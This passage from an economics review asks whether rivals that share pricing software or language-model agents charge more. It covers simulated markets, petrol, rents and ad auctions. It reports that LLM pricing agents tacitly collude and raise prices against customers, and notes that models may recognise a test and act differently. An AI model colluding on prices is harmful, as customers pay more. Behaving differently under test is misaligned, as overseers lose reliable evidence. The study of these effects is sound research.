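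Shared software could make the problem worse by leading sellers to test prices at the same time. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) models sellers whose common repricing tool makes them more likely to test a new price in the same period, which changes where prices settle. This route to high prices is more believable than Cao and Hu's because it doesn't require pooled profits, only a tool that runs its clients' tests on the same schedule. A vendor can easily remedy it by randomising the timing of each client's tests separately.

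### Different suppliers and private data

Suppose the sellers use different models that lean the same way only because of some common influence. The two leans are the same draw in a fraction u of rounds and independent draws in the rest. With r = 1.5 and f = 0.9, high prices can last only if u is more than about 0.52. With perfect fidelity, the threshold falls to a third. Having two model suppliers would therefore protect customers if the models were mostly independent, but not if they were near copies.

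Cao and Hu argue in the first version of their paper that rival models may well be similar because of overlapping training data, distillation, and human raters who apply similar standards at every developer. Evidence from Kim and colleagues on wrong answers supports this. Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, also found real similarity across 50 language models, although varying the prompts produced some diversity. None of these papers measures u for prices. The June version of Cao and Hu's paper lists diversifying suppliers among the things that push a market towards competitive prices, a more hopeful emphasis than in January.

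Private data probably matters more than the choice of supplier. Cao and Hu's sellers ask for advice without giving the model any history, so their recommendations differ only by chance. A real shop would include its own stock, costs and recent sales, and two shops with different figures would often get different recommendations even from the same model. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, giving the sellers unequal access to data lowered prices from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it.

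Cao and Hu leave open how having more sellers would affect prices. With five shops, it is more likely that at least one gets a low price recommendation and takes the others' customers. But if the shared model tends to recommend high prices, that tendency affects all five shops at once.

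## Experiments comparing rivals on the same model with rivals on different models

If sharing a model softens competition, sellers that use the same model should charge more than sellers that use different ones. Real shops rarely reveal which model they use, so researchers test this in simulated markets, where they assign each seller a language model that sets its prices. In these experiments, prices depend heavily on which models the sellers use and much less on whether rivals use the same one. Sharing a model sometimes raises prices and sometimes lowers them.

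### The simulated market

Most of the experiments copy a market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each firm sells one product that costs 1 to make. With two firms, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

w1 / (w1 + w2 + 1), where w = e^(4 × (2 − p))

and p is a firm's price. The 1 stands for customers who buy nothing, so a firm that cuts its price gains some customers from its rival and some who would otherwise have stayed at home.

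The competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Per 100 customers, each firm earns about 22 at the competitive price and 34 at the monopoly price, so two firms that earn 28 each have a collusion index of 0.5. Firms are tempted to undercut each other here too. If one firm stays at 1.92 and the other cuts to about 1.66, the second earns 41 and the first earns 20.

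Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs compete in this market. Such a program keeps a score for every price in every situation it can face, raises the scores of prices that earned high profits, and sometimes tries another price at random. The programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. After a price cut, they charged low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

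Few shops could use such a program, because it needs so much training. In a later experiment, Keppo and colleagues counted a Q-learner as trained only once its preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two firms an agent, a program that gets a price from GPT-4 in every round. Each prompt contained both firms' prices from the last 100 rounds, the firm's own sales and profits, and notes the model had written in the previous round. The prompt instructed the model to maximise long-run profit. The agents were given no description of how demand worked and could communicate only through their prices.

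The researchers compared two prompts that differed in a few lines. The first repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermines profitability. The second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, in 21 runs of 300 rounds each. With the first prompt, prices were much higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. When the researchers asked GPT-4 under the first prompt, it also said that undercutting usually sells more, so the hint in the second prompt gave it no new information.

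Fish and colleagues also looked for the reason. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. The researchers rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the round. The price rose by about 4 cents, compared with a monopoly margin of 92 cents.

They interpret this as a fear of retaliation, and they found that agents did cut their prices after a rival's cut. But the average response was small. With the first prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 1 cent in the round after a rival's 10-cent cut, and by about 2 cents in the long run if the rival kept its price there. A firm that cut from 1.92 to 1.66 against such a rival would earn about 39 in every later round, up from 34. If agents respond as mildly to large cuts as they do on average, high prices lasted because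 the agents never found out how much a cut would earn them. That explanation is closer to the shared mistakes described in the previous section than to an effective threat of punishment.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79. The average profit was 27.2, which gives a collusion index of about 0.43, so the better model still didn't compete fully.

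The particular model matters a lot, however. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran the design with DeepSeek-V3.1 because GPT-4 was too expensive. The two firms again shared a model and a prompt, and the first prompt again led to higher prices than the second. But only about 5% of runs with the first prompt ended above the monopoly price, and the average price with the second was below the competitive level that theory predicts.

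None of these runs includes rivals on different models, so they can't show what sharing a model does. The closest is a test in which Fish and colleagues gave one firm the first prompt and its rival the second. Prices stayed above the competitive level. The agent with the first prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself, and its rival undercut it and earned more.

### One model with different settings

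Keppo and colleagues asked whether high prices survive when the sellers differ. They start from the condition for tacit collusion and add the chance that a firm notices its rival's price cut. In the two-firm example with a competitive price of 4 and a monopoly price of 6, suppose the firms can choose only between those two prices. A firm that cuts from 6 to 4 earns 40 where it earned 36, and once its rival notices, both earn 32. If the rival notices with probability ρ in each round, high prices last only when the discount factor is at least

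1 / (1 + ρ)

That is 0.5 if the rival always notices a price cut and 0.8 if it notices one in four. The condition has to hold for both firms, so the arrangement ends if either firm is impatient or can't see prices.

The agents in the main experiment ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers set the agents' patience by writing a discount factor into the prompt, 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

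| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
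| A large and a small patient agent | 1.78 | 21% |

In the rows on patience and data, both sellers still use the same model, but the gap between their prices and the competitive level fell by half or more. A shared model is therefore not enough to keep prices high.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. In their patience experiment, however, including an impatient seller lowered prices, but the difference in patience had no visible effect beyond that. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents, about 0% above it with two impatient ones, and 10% above it with one of each, which is almost exactly halfway. We can't make the same comparison for data access, because the experiment has no market in which neither seller sees the other's prices.

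The results for Q-learners look stronger than they are. Those markets never settled, so the researchers reported the lowest price in the last round, while the other rows show averages over both sellers. The large and small agents are both Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model, so they provide little evidence about models from competing developers.

The researchers repeated the main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, five times each. Two patient agents set prices 57% above the competitive level, compared with 36% when the agents had unequal patience and 42% when they had unequal data. These differences between sellers removed between a quarter and two-fifths of the increase, compared with more than half for the DeepSeek agents. The 57% corresponds to a price of 2.31, which is so far above the monopoly price that it hurts the sellers too. If both charged 2.31,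 each would earn about 24 per 100 customers, hardly more than in full competition. At 2.00, the average price of the pair with unequal patience, each would earn about 33, so differences between the sellers lowered prices and raised profits.

More sellers usually make collusion harder. Keppo and colleagues report price rises of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five copies of the DeepSeek agent, but they measure all three against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so the table measures each rise against the competitive price for that number of sellers.

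| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price for a market of three, which is also 2.00. Five sellers never settled on a price, and their figure is again the lowest price in the last round. That price was still well above the competitive level, so the experiment doesn't show that a fifth seller restores competition.

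### Four suppliers in one market

To separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of the model itself, an experiment needs markets where every firm uses model A, markets where every firm uses model B, and markets where some firms use A and others use B. If only the choice of model matters, prices in the mixed markets should be close to the average of prices in the other two. If sharing a model softens competition, prices in the mixed markets should be below that average.

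Lee compared rivals on the same model with rivals on different models, using four firms and the cheapest models of four suppliers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. He tested all eleven compositions in which the firms use one model, two models with two firms on each, or four different models. He ran each composition 20 times for 200 rounds. The prompt was a shortened version of the one that had led to the highest prices with GPT-4, and the agents saw the last 20 rounds. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

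The table shows the last 50 rounds. For each mixed market, the "average of parts" columns give the mean across the same-model markets for the models it contains.

| Market | Collusion index | Average of parts | Price | Average of parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | – |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | – |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | – |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | – |
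| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 |

Firms in the four same-model markets captured between none and 79% of the monopoly gain. In 14 of 20 runs, the GPT firms' profits collapsed because their prices drifted up to around 3, where too many customers stopped buying, and not because the firms competed.

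Lee concludes that mixing models doesn't reduce collusion by itself. The index averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the same-model ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Three of the seven mixed markets, all containing Gemini, scored higher than the average of the same-model markets for the models they combined. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market. That result is fragile because, after a correction for making seven comparisons, it is significant on only one of his two tests.

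But the index measures profits, and customers care about prices. In all seven mixed markets, the price was below the average of what the same models charged in same-model markets. Prices averaged 2.08 in same-model markets and 1.72 in mixed ones. Most of this gap comes from GPT, whose price drift stopped or slowed when other models were present. Among markets without GPT, the averages were 1.90 and 1.82, and prices in the same-model markets ranged from 1.51 to 2.29. So mixing models may lower prices slightly, but which models are in the market matters far more.

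For that reason, using more suppliers can also raise prices. The average price was 1.51 in a market of four DeepSeek firms and 1.82 when two of the four used Gemini instead. A competition authority that pushed the DeepSeek firms to diversify could have raised prices by 20%.

The other direct comparison, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' *Institutional AI* (2026), used a market in which two firms choose how much of two products to make, and each firm is better at making one of them. The firms can collude by each leaving one product to the other. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. The mixed pairs divided the market about as much as the same-model pairs did. Because this result also appeared with other models and another form of collusion, it is more credible that using the same model isn't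 the main cause.

### Who leads and who profits

In Lee's markets, the models' first prices explain much of the outcome. With no history to go on, every Gemini firm in every run opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini firms changed their price in only 8% of rounds and Claude firms in 3%. When a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their own price in the next round only about one time in five.

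Prices tend to stop falling at a higher level in markets that contain Gemini. DeepSeek firms react more to undercutting in the early rounds and pull the price down before it freezes. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half of the competitive profit.

The firms that kept the price high profited less from it than their rivals did. When Gemini firms competed with DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and had a collusion index of 0.59, while the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. DeepSeek earned more than its partner in every pairing. Claude came second, Gemini third and GPT last.

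The two-firm example with prices of 4 and 6 shows why. If firm 1 charges 6 and firm 2 charges 5.5, firm 1 earns 33 and firm 2 earns 38.5. Firm 1 earns more than the 32 it would get in full competition, but less than the 35.75 it would get by matching firm 2's price. Economists call this pattern price leadership, and in the usual theory the leader accepts the smaller share because its high price keeps market prices up. The Gemini firms may instead have just stopped adjusting their prices.

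This could limit how long such prices last in real markets. A firm that compares pricing tools by profit would switch from the model that leads on price to one that follows. If all four firms ended up with DeepSeek, the average price would fall to about 1.51 and each would earn less than before. With the prompts Fish and colleagues used, the agent that undercut also earned more than the one that held its price. However, Lee didn't test a single firm switching, so it isn't certain that switching would raise that firm's profit.

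### What the model sees

Two firms can run the same model and still give it very different information. *How language model agents reshape price competition* tests Gemini 3 Flash in a set-up like that of Fish and colleagues, then changes one part at a time. In the starting version, each agent sees past rounds, including the rival's prices, and picks a new price every round. Two such agents reached roughly the monopoly price.

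Having the model give a range of prices with probabilities instead of one price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Replacing the list of past rounds with a summary of how each price had performed had a similar effect. When both changes were combined with a range of prices and a new decision only every 50 rounds, the index was 0.13. All runs used the same model. Each result is an average of five runs, and single runs varied widely, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

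When the agents saw raw history and the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival. When they saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden, only 3% to 6% did, and the rest discussed which of the agent's own prices had sold well.

The effect was even larger in a second market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Two agents with the full history and visible prices left customers with 15% of the gains from trade, while two copies with summaries, hidden prices and less frequent decisions left them with 95%.

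Hiding prices from rivals doesn't always help customers. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices worked, because its rival kept returning to them. Prices cycled but stayed well above the competitive level, and the agent with less information took 71% of the profit.

Sellers can reach a high price without sharing a model, or even without both using one. In another run, Gemini played against a simple rule that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after a round without one. Gemini matched the rule's price from the third round on. Each tie counted as a sale, so the rule kept raising its price, and by round 21 both were charging the highest price customers would pay. Both results come from single runs, so they show that an outcome is possible but not how common it is.

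These results suggest that, for two real shops, buying the same pricing assistant matters more than buying access to the same model, because the assistant's vendor decides what information the model gets and how often it acts for every client.

### Telling the agents not to collude

An obvious remedy is to tell the agents in the prompt to avoid collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5-mini, this lowered prices too far. Given the instruction without any explanation of how to follow it, two patient agents charged about 1.04. That is barely above cost and would leave each firm with about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would add the instruction voluntarily.

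Other models reacted less. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices but left some above the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and a third seller that charged random prices pushed them lower still. In *Institutional AI*, a ban in the prompt didn't reliably reduce market division, but a system that monitored the agents and enforced rules did. A rule that relies on prompt wording would need retesting for every model, and probably for every new version.

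### From the simulation to a shop

All the models in Lee's study were cheap, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Results for one version of a model are a poor guide to another, as OpenAI's models show. In the four-firm market, GPT-5 nano's prices drifted far above the monopoly price, and its sellers earned less than they would have in full competition. In the two-firm market, the prices set by GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort settled between the competitive and monopoly levels. Lee expects his ranking of models to be out of date soon. A finding that "Claude colludes" or "GPT doesn't" would apply only to the version, prompt and market tested.

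The opening rounds are probably the least realistic part of these experiments. The simulated sellers start with no history, so their first prices are whatever the model tends to produce, and in many runs prices stay near the level reached in those rounds. Real competing shops already have prices when they install their software. If those prices are close to the competitive level, the same agents might keep them there. None of these studies starts from such prices, though it would be easy to test.

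Demand is also much simpler than in real markets. It stays the same in every round, apart from one robustness check in which Fish and colleagues varied it slightly at random, and costs never change, which makes it easy for prices to stay still. The models may also recognise a textbook price game with a stated unit cost as a test, since their training data includes plenty of economics, and they may behave differently when setting prices for real products. In Lee's study, the Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek agents used some form of the word "collude" in their notes in 21% to 34% of rounds.

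Rivals in these experiments are also more alike than real ones. Even when they use different models, Lee's sellers have the same prompt, costs and history format. The experiments could therefore understate the benefit of using different suppliers, if vendors also give their tools different objectives and data.

The studies also don't test Cao and Hu's theory, in which sharing could matter because one adviser learns from all its clients. Nobody retrained a model on the sellers' results, and Fish and colleagues made sure that their queries didn't go into any model's training. An experiment testing the theory would have to include the supplier as well as the sellers.

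Finally, no manager can overrule the agents' prices in these experiments. Managers could push prices up or down. A manager who noticed that cutting the price from 1.92 to 1.66 would raise profit from 34 to 41 might order the cut. But Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut their competitors and earned less.

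## Evidence from markets where rivals share pricing software or bidding agents

There is little field data on rivals that use the same language model to set prices. Even for pricing software in general, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, call the evidence on collusion "notably sparse". The best evidence comes from older, single-purpose tools, such as those that set fuel prices or rents or bid for advertising space.

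### German petrol

Germany publishes petrol stations' prices, and software that learns to set them became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these prices to study what happened to margins when stations adopted the software. Their study appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024.

The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from behaviour. For each station, they looked for abrupt changes in how often it repriced, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations did, mostly in the summer of 2017, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers.

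Stations that buy new software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that head offices help pay for new technology. This works only if a head office that subsidises the software doesn't also change its stations' prices in other ways at the same time.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing software raised gas stations' margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The estimates grew in later versions. Clark and Ershov report that margins rose by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted, compared with markets where none had.

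The comparison with isolated stations is the most persuasive part, because better demand forecasts should help a station with no rivals too. Forecasting alone therefore doesn't explain why the gains were concentrated where stations compete.

Clark and Ershov also report that, in markets where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a rise. In the two-firm example, a firm that cuts its price from 6 to 4.5 earns 40.5 while its rival stays at 6. If the rival's software matches the cut at once, both earn 33.75, less than the 36 they earned before, so the cut is never profitable. The researchers identified adopters partly by their faster reactions to rivals, which accounts for some of the increase in speed but not for the difference between cuts and rises.

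Any two programs that track each other's prices could do this, even if different companies made them. The data don't show whether the stations in a market used the same supplier, so Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software. Until then, the petrol study is good evidence that pricing software can soften competition but weak evidence that sharing a supplier does.

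### Harrington's adoption-rate test

In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, Harrington (2024) proposes comparing adopters' prices at different adoption rates to tell whether firms agreed to adopt a shared tool or each bought it independently.

If a group of firms agrees to adopt the same pricing software, the supplier can set prices as the group's cartel manager would. A larger group leaves fewer outsiders to undercut it, so the adopters' average price rises with the adoption rate. If each firm decides independently whether to adopt, the supplier earns most by keeping the adopters' average price competitive, as in Harrington and Ortner's model, so that price doesn't change with the adoption rate.

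The table applies Harrington's formulas to the running example, with many firms instead of two, so each firm's sales depend on its own price and its rivals' average price.

| Adoption rate | Adopters' average price if they agreed | Non-adopters' price if adopters agreed | Everyone's average price if firms decided independently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 25% | 4.29 | 4.02 | 4.00 |
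| 50% | 4.68 | 4.10 | 4.00 |
| 75% | 5.22 | 4.24 | 4.00 |
| 100% | 6.00 | – | 4.00 |

An agreement among the first quarter of firms raises their price by only 7%, while bringing in the last quarter adds another 15%. The test is therefore least sensitive when adoption is low, which is when an authority would most want a warning.

Harrington prefers that an authority track adopters' prices as the adoption rate changes, rather than check whether adopters charge more than non-adopters. Adopters may have lower costs and so charge less than non-adopters even when they collude.

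But adoption and prices can rise together for other reasons. Suppose half the firms use the tool in one town and a quarter in another. In the table below, the firms have an agreement in the first row only. In the second row, demand is stronger in the high-adoption town (the sales formula starts from 14 instead of 12), perhaps because growing markets attract software salespeople. In the third row, each unit costs the firms in that town 1 more.

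| Explanation | Price at 25% adoption | Price at 50% adoption | Adopter's sales at 25% | Adopter's sales at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms agreed to adopt | 4.29 | 4.68 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Stronger demand where adoption is higher | 4.00 | 4.67 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Higher costs where adoption is higher | 4.00 | 4.67 | 8.0 | 7.3 |

Prices alone can't distinguish an agreement among rivals from stronger demand or higher costs, since all three can raise prices. Sales data help because stronger demand increases sales, while an agreement reduces them. Higher costs also reduce sales, so the test needs either cost data or differences in software adoption that are unrelated to costs. Harrington suggests that adoption might vary because the supplier has too few staff to install the software everywhere at once.

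The test has more difficulty with a supplier that acts alone. The supplier might build a markup into its tool without telling its clients, or its software might underestimate how many customers a client would lose by raising its price. Either could make prices rise with adoption even though the clients agreed to nothing. A positive result is therefore better evidence of softer competition than of an agreement.

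The test can also miss collusion. If every firm colludes, including those that don't use the tool, prices are at the monopoly level whatever the adoption rate. A supplier that knows about the test could flatten its prices to pass it, though it would lose some profit.

Harrington cites the petrol study as proof that the test is workable. However, the test requires the share of stations using one supplier's software, while the study's adoption rate counts stations using any supplier's software.

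### American rents

Calder-Wang and Kim used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out when American property managers started using rent-setting software and which product they chose, information the petrol study lacks. They combined this with yearly rents and occupancy for about 37,000 apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 about a quarter of the buildings, containing a third of the apartments, used such software.

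Until late 2017, almost all of these buildings used either RealPage's YieldStar or the Rainmaker Group's Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage then bought LRO but says it kept the two systems and their databases separate.

Rent-setting software can change rents simply by reacting faster to the market. In 2009, at the depth of the recession, buildings with the software charged about 4% less than comparable buildings without it. In 2015, during the recovery, they charged about 3% more. A tool that only coordinated landlords wouldn't produce the 2009 discount, so Calder-Wang and Kim conclude that the software made rents more responsive. The evidence would be stronger if occupancy had clearly been higher in the cheaper buildings, but in 2009 it was at most 0.4 percentage points higher, and the difference wasn't significant in two of their three methods.

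Faster reactions also explain part of the later rise. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without the software charged markups 21% below their most profitable level in 2012–2015 and 29% below it in 2016–2019. When software raises markups toward that level, tenants pay more, but competition hasn't weakened.

To look for coordination, the researchers compared users of the software in neighbourhoods with different adoption rates, which is close to Harrington's test with occupancy added. Going from none of a neighbourhood's buildings using YieldStar to all of them was associated with 4% higher rents and 4 points lower occupancy at YieldStar buildings. For LRO, rents were 7% higher and occupancy was 5.6 points lower. YieldStar users' rents were not significantly associated with LRO's adoption rate, nor were LRO users' rents with YieldStar's. When the researchers used larger areas, the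 association between YieldStar adoption and rents was no longer statistically significant.

Strong demand is unlikely to explain the higher rents, because occupancy fell. But the landlords seem to gain little. If a building raises its rents by 4% and its occupancy falls from 93% to 89%, its rental income hardly changes, and it gains only what it saves by having fewer tenants.

Higher costs could still explain both patterns. To test this, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten metropolitan areas choose between buildings. They also compared theories of pricing by the costs each implies, as Backus and colleagues had done for cereal. They estimate that a building loses about 3.3% of its tenants if it alone raises its rent by 1%, but only 1.3% if all the buildings in the data do the same. Landlords who price jointly can therefore charge more.

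For 2009–2017, the data fitted joint profit maximisation among users of the same software, whether YieldStar or LRO, significantly better than independent pricing. The test found no significant coordination between YieldStar users and LRO users. It only ranks one theory against another, so it doesn't show how complete the coordination was. Even a model in which users gave other users' profits a weight of 0.1 fitted significantly better than one with a weight of zero.

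The estimated overcharge is the difference between the markups that the two theories imply. In 2019 it averaged $25 a month per flat, or 1.4% of the average rent in the sample. Calder-Wang and Kim apply this to 4.2 million flats nationwide, which comes to about $1.26 billion a year. (Their paper gives $1.5 billion, but its monthly total of $105 million implies the lower figure.) If the merged RealPage had coordinated all its customers, the average overcharge would have been $53 a month.

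The estimate leaves out any rise in rents at buildings without the software, whose owners can charge more when their rivals do. It also assumes full coordination, which goes beyond what the test establishes, so it could be too low or too high.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) tried to isolate the same effect. It estimated $70 a month per flat in buildings that use such software, and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023, according to a housing coalition's summary, NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) shows that this estimate relies on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work, in which a building lost 4.8% of its tenants if it alone raised rents by 1%, and 1.9% if rents rose by 1% generally. The estimate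 also combined users of RealPage's own products with users of LRO, although Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant coordination between the two groups before the merger. The $25 figure is therefore the better guide to the period Calder-Wang and Kim studied, but it may be too low for later years if RealPage has since brought the two groups together.

### Empty flats and full buildings

Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol give a more benign account, summarised on the economics blog Managerial Econ (2026). A building has a fixed number of flats, so when it is nearly full it can't take in many tenants who leave a more expensive rival. The two buildings therefore barely compete and have little to gain from colluding. A PYMNTS article uses the same work to explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is so small.

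This makes a small overcharge easier to understand, but it doesn't explain why the data favoured joint pricing among users of the same product and not across products, because a tight housing market affects both groups.

The worry about timing is more serious. A landlord may sensibly leave a flat empty today in the hope of letting it for more next month, and in a model that leaves out time, this could look like market power. Calder-Wang and Kim partly account for this by allowing costs to rise as a building fills up, and to do so differently for users and non-users of the software. They argue that waiting matters less for a twelve-month lease than for a hotel room, and warn against using their test in markets where it matters more.

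The data also have limits. Rents are yearly, and the records show only which company managed each building in 2019, so a building that changed managers may count as a software user too early. Calder-Wang and Kim argue that this makes coordination harder to detect. In slides for a February 2026 talk at the Federal Trade Commission, they stress that their results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

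### Pooling rivals' data

Unlike the petrol study, RealPage's tools raise the question of what happens when a supplier combines private information from competing clients. The Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice* cites investigative reports that RealPage's YieldStar collects data on occupancy, renewals, discounts and the rents that other participating landlords charge. RealPage says its software relies mainly on a building's own records and uses combined, anonymised rents to help estimate how sensitive renters are to price.

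A supplier of pricing software that combines records from clients whose prices move together could easily underestimate how many customers one client would lose by raising its price alone. If it gave that estimate to every client, it would push them all towards the monopoly price without intending to coordinate them. Calder-Wang and Kim say they can't tell whether RealPage's software estimates how renters respond when one landlord raises its rents or when all of RealPage's clients do.

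Pooling information could also strengthen competition. Froeb and his co-authors argue that landlords who know current occupancy compete for tenants in each market condition as it arises, not just on average. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) begins to separate the effects of information sharing and collusion for RealPage, using a model in which sharing alone can change rents.

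According to the government's complaint, LRO didn't need the same type and quantity of competitors' private data as YieldStar. Yet Calder-Wang and Kim found joint pricing among LRO's users too, and the link between adoption and rents was, if anything, stronger for LRO. If LRO's users were coordinating, they apparently didn't need to pool as much private data as YieldStar's users did. A ban on using such data might therefore leave part of the overcharge in place.

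Harrington also doubts that sharing private data proves an agreement. Plaintiffs argue that no landlord would give such data to a supplier that also serves its rivals unless the rivals did the same. But a landlord may gain from better pricing whether or not its rivals share their data, and a client that receives only a recommended price can learn very little about other clients' data.

### Advertising auctions

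When rivals share an agent that buys for them, weaker competition lowers prices instead of raising them. Search engines auction the advertising slots on their results pages, and many advertisers hire a marketing agency to bid on their behalf. Some agencies bid for several competitors at once.

Suppose three shops want the two ad slots on a search results page. The top slot brings 100 clicks and the lower one 60. A click is worth 10 to the first shop, 8 to the second and 3 to the third, and each shop bids its own value. In the type of auction that Google, Microsoft Bing and Yahoo have used, each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. The first shop pays 800 and the second pays 180, so the search engine collects 980.

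Now the first two shops hire the same agency, which lowers the second shop's bid from 8 to 3.01. The second shop keeps its slot and still pays 180. The first shop pays 301, and the search engine's income falls to 481. Neither client loses anything, so neither has a reason to complain. Because the agency places both bids, it doesn't have to fear that one client will cheat.

In a theoretical analysis, *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020) find that a shared agency can reduce the search engine's revenue and make the allocation of ad slots less efficient. An auction used by Facebook, in which each advertiser pays for the loss it causes the others, does better on both counts, even though economists have long known it to be vulnerable to collusion.

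In *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (2021), Decarolis and Rovigatti found that Google's revenue from keyword auctions fell when mergers between agencies put more of the bidding under one agency's control. Such mergers are better evidence than a firm's own decision to hire an agency, for the same reason that the merger of two fund managers was useful in the airline debate. But a larger agency may also bid more skilfully, which would lower its clients' costs without any coordination between them.

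### How far this carries over to language models

These tools differ from a general-purpose model in ways that matter for competition.

| | Shared pricing tool or bidding agent | General-purpose language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the objective | Mostly the supplier, which designs the pricing or bidding rule | The client, in its instructions |
| Whose data it uses | Often many clients' private records | Mostly the client's own, plus the text used in training |
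| How closely clients follow it | Often closely, and an agency places the bids itself | Anything from a suggestion to automatic price changes |
| How narrow the market is | One trade, often with many local rivals as clients | Almost every trade |

The first two differences probably explain why the rental evidence suggests more harm to competition than the laboratory evidence does. Lee found that sellers on the same model didn't collude reliably more than sellers on different ones, while Calder-Wang and Kim found joint pricing only among users of the same software. Lee's sellers shared a model, but nobody designed a rule for them as a group or combined their records. A vendor that builds a rent-setting assistant on a language model can do both. If it does, the rental study is the more relevant evidence.

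Estimates of how closely clients follow pricing advice differ even for RealPage. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a press report that managers accept 80% to 90% of its recommendations. The government's complaint gives about half that share for new leases priced within 1% of the recommendation, though the two figures may measure different things. For petrol, Clark and Ershov report developers' claims that most stations let the software run without human intervention. A language model that can change a shop's prices directly would be more like the petrol software than like a chatbot that answers a manager's question.

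Specialised tools can also dominate a small market even when ownership is not very concentrated. In the Seattle area in 2019, the HHI was 61 for apartment owners, 287 for management companies and about 2,800 for pricing software. A developer's share of all AI use isn't a comparable figure, because it doesn't show how many Seattle landlords ask its model what rent to charge.

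## Correlated decisions beyond pricing: hiring, trading and product design

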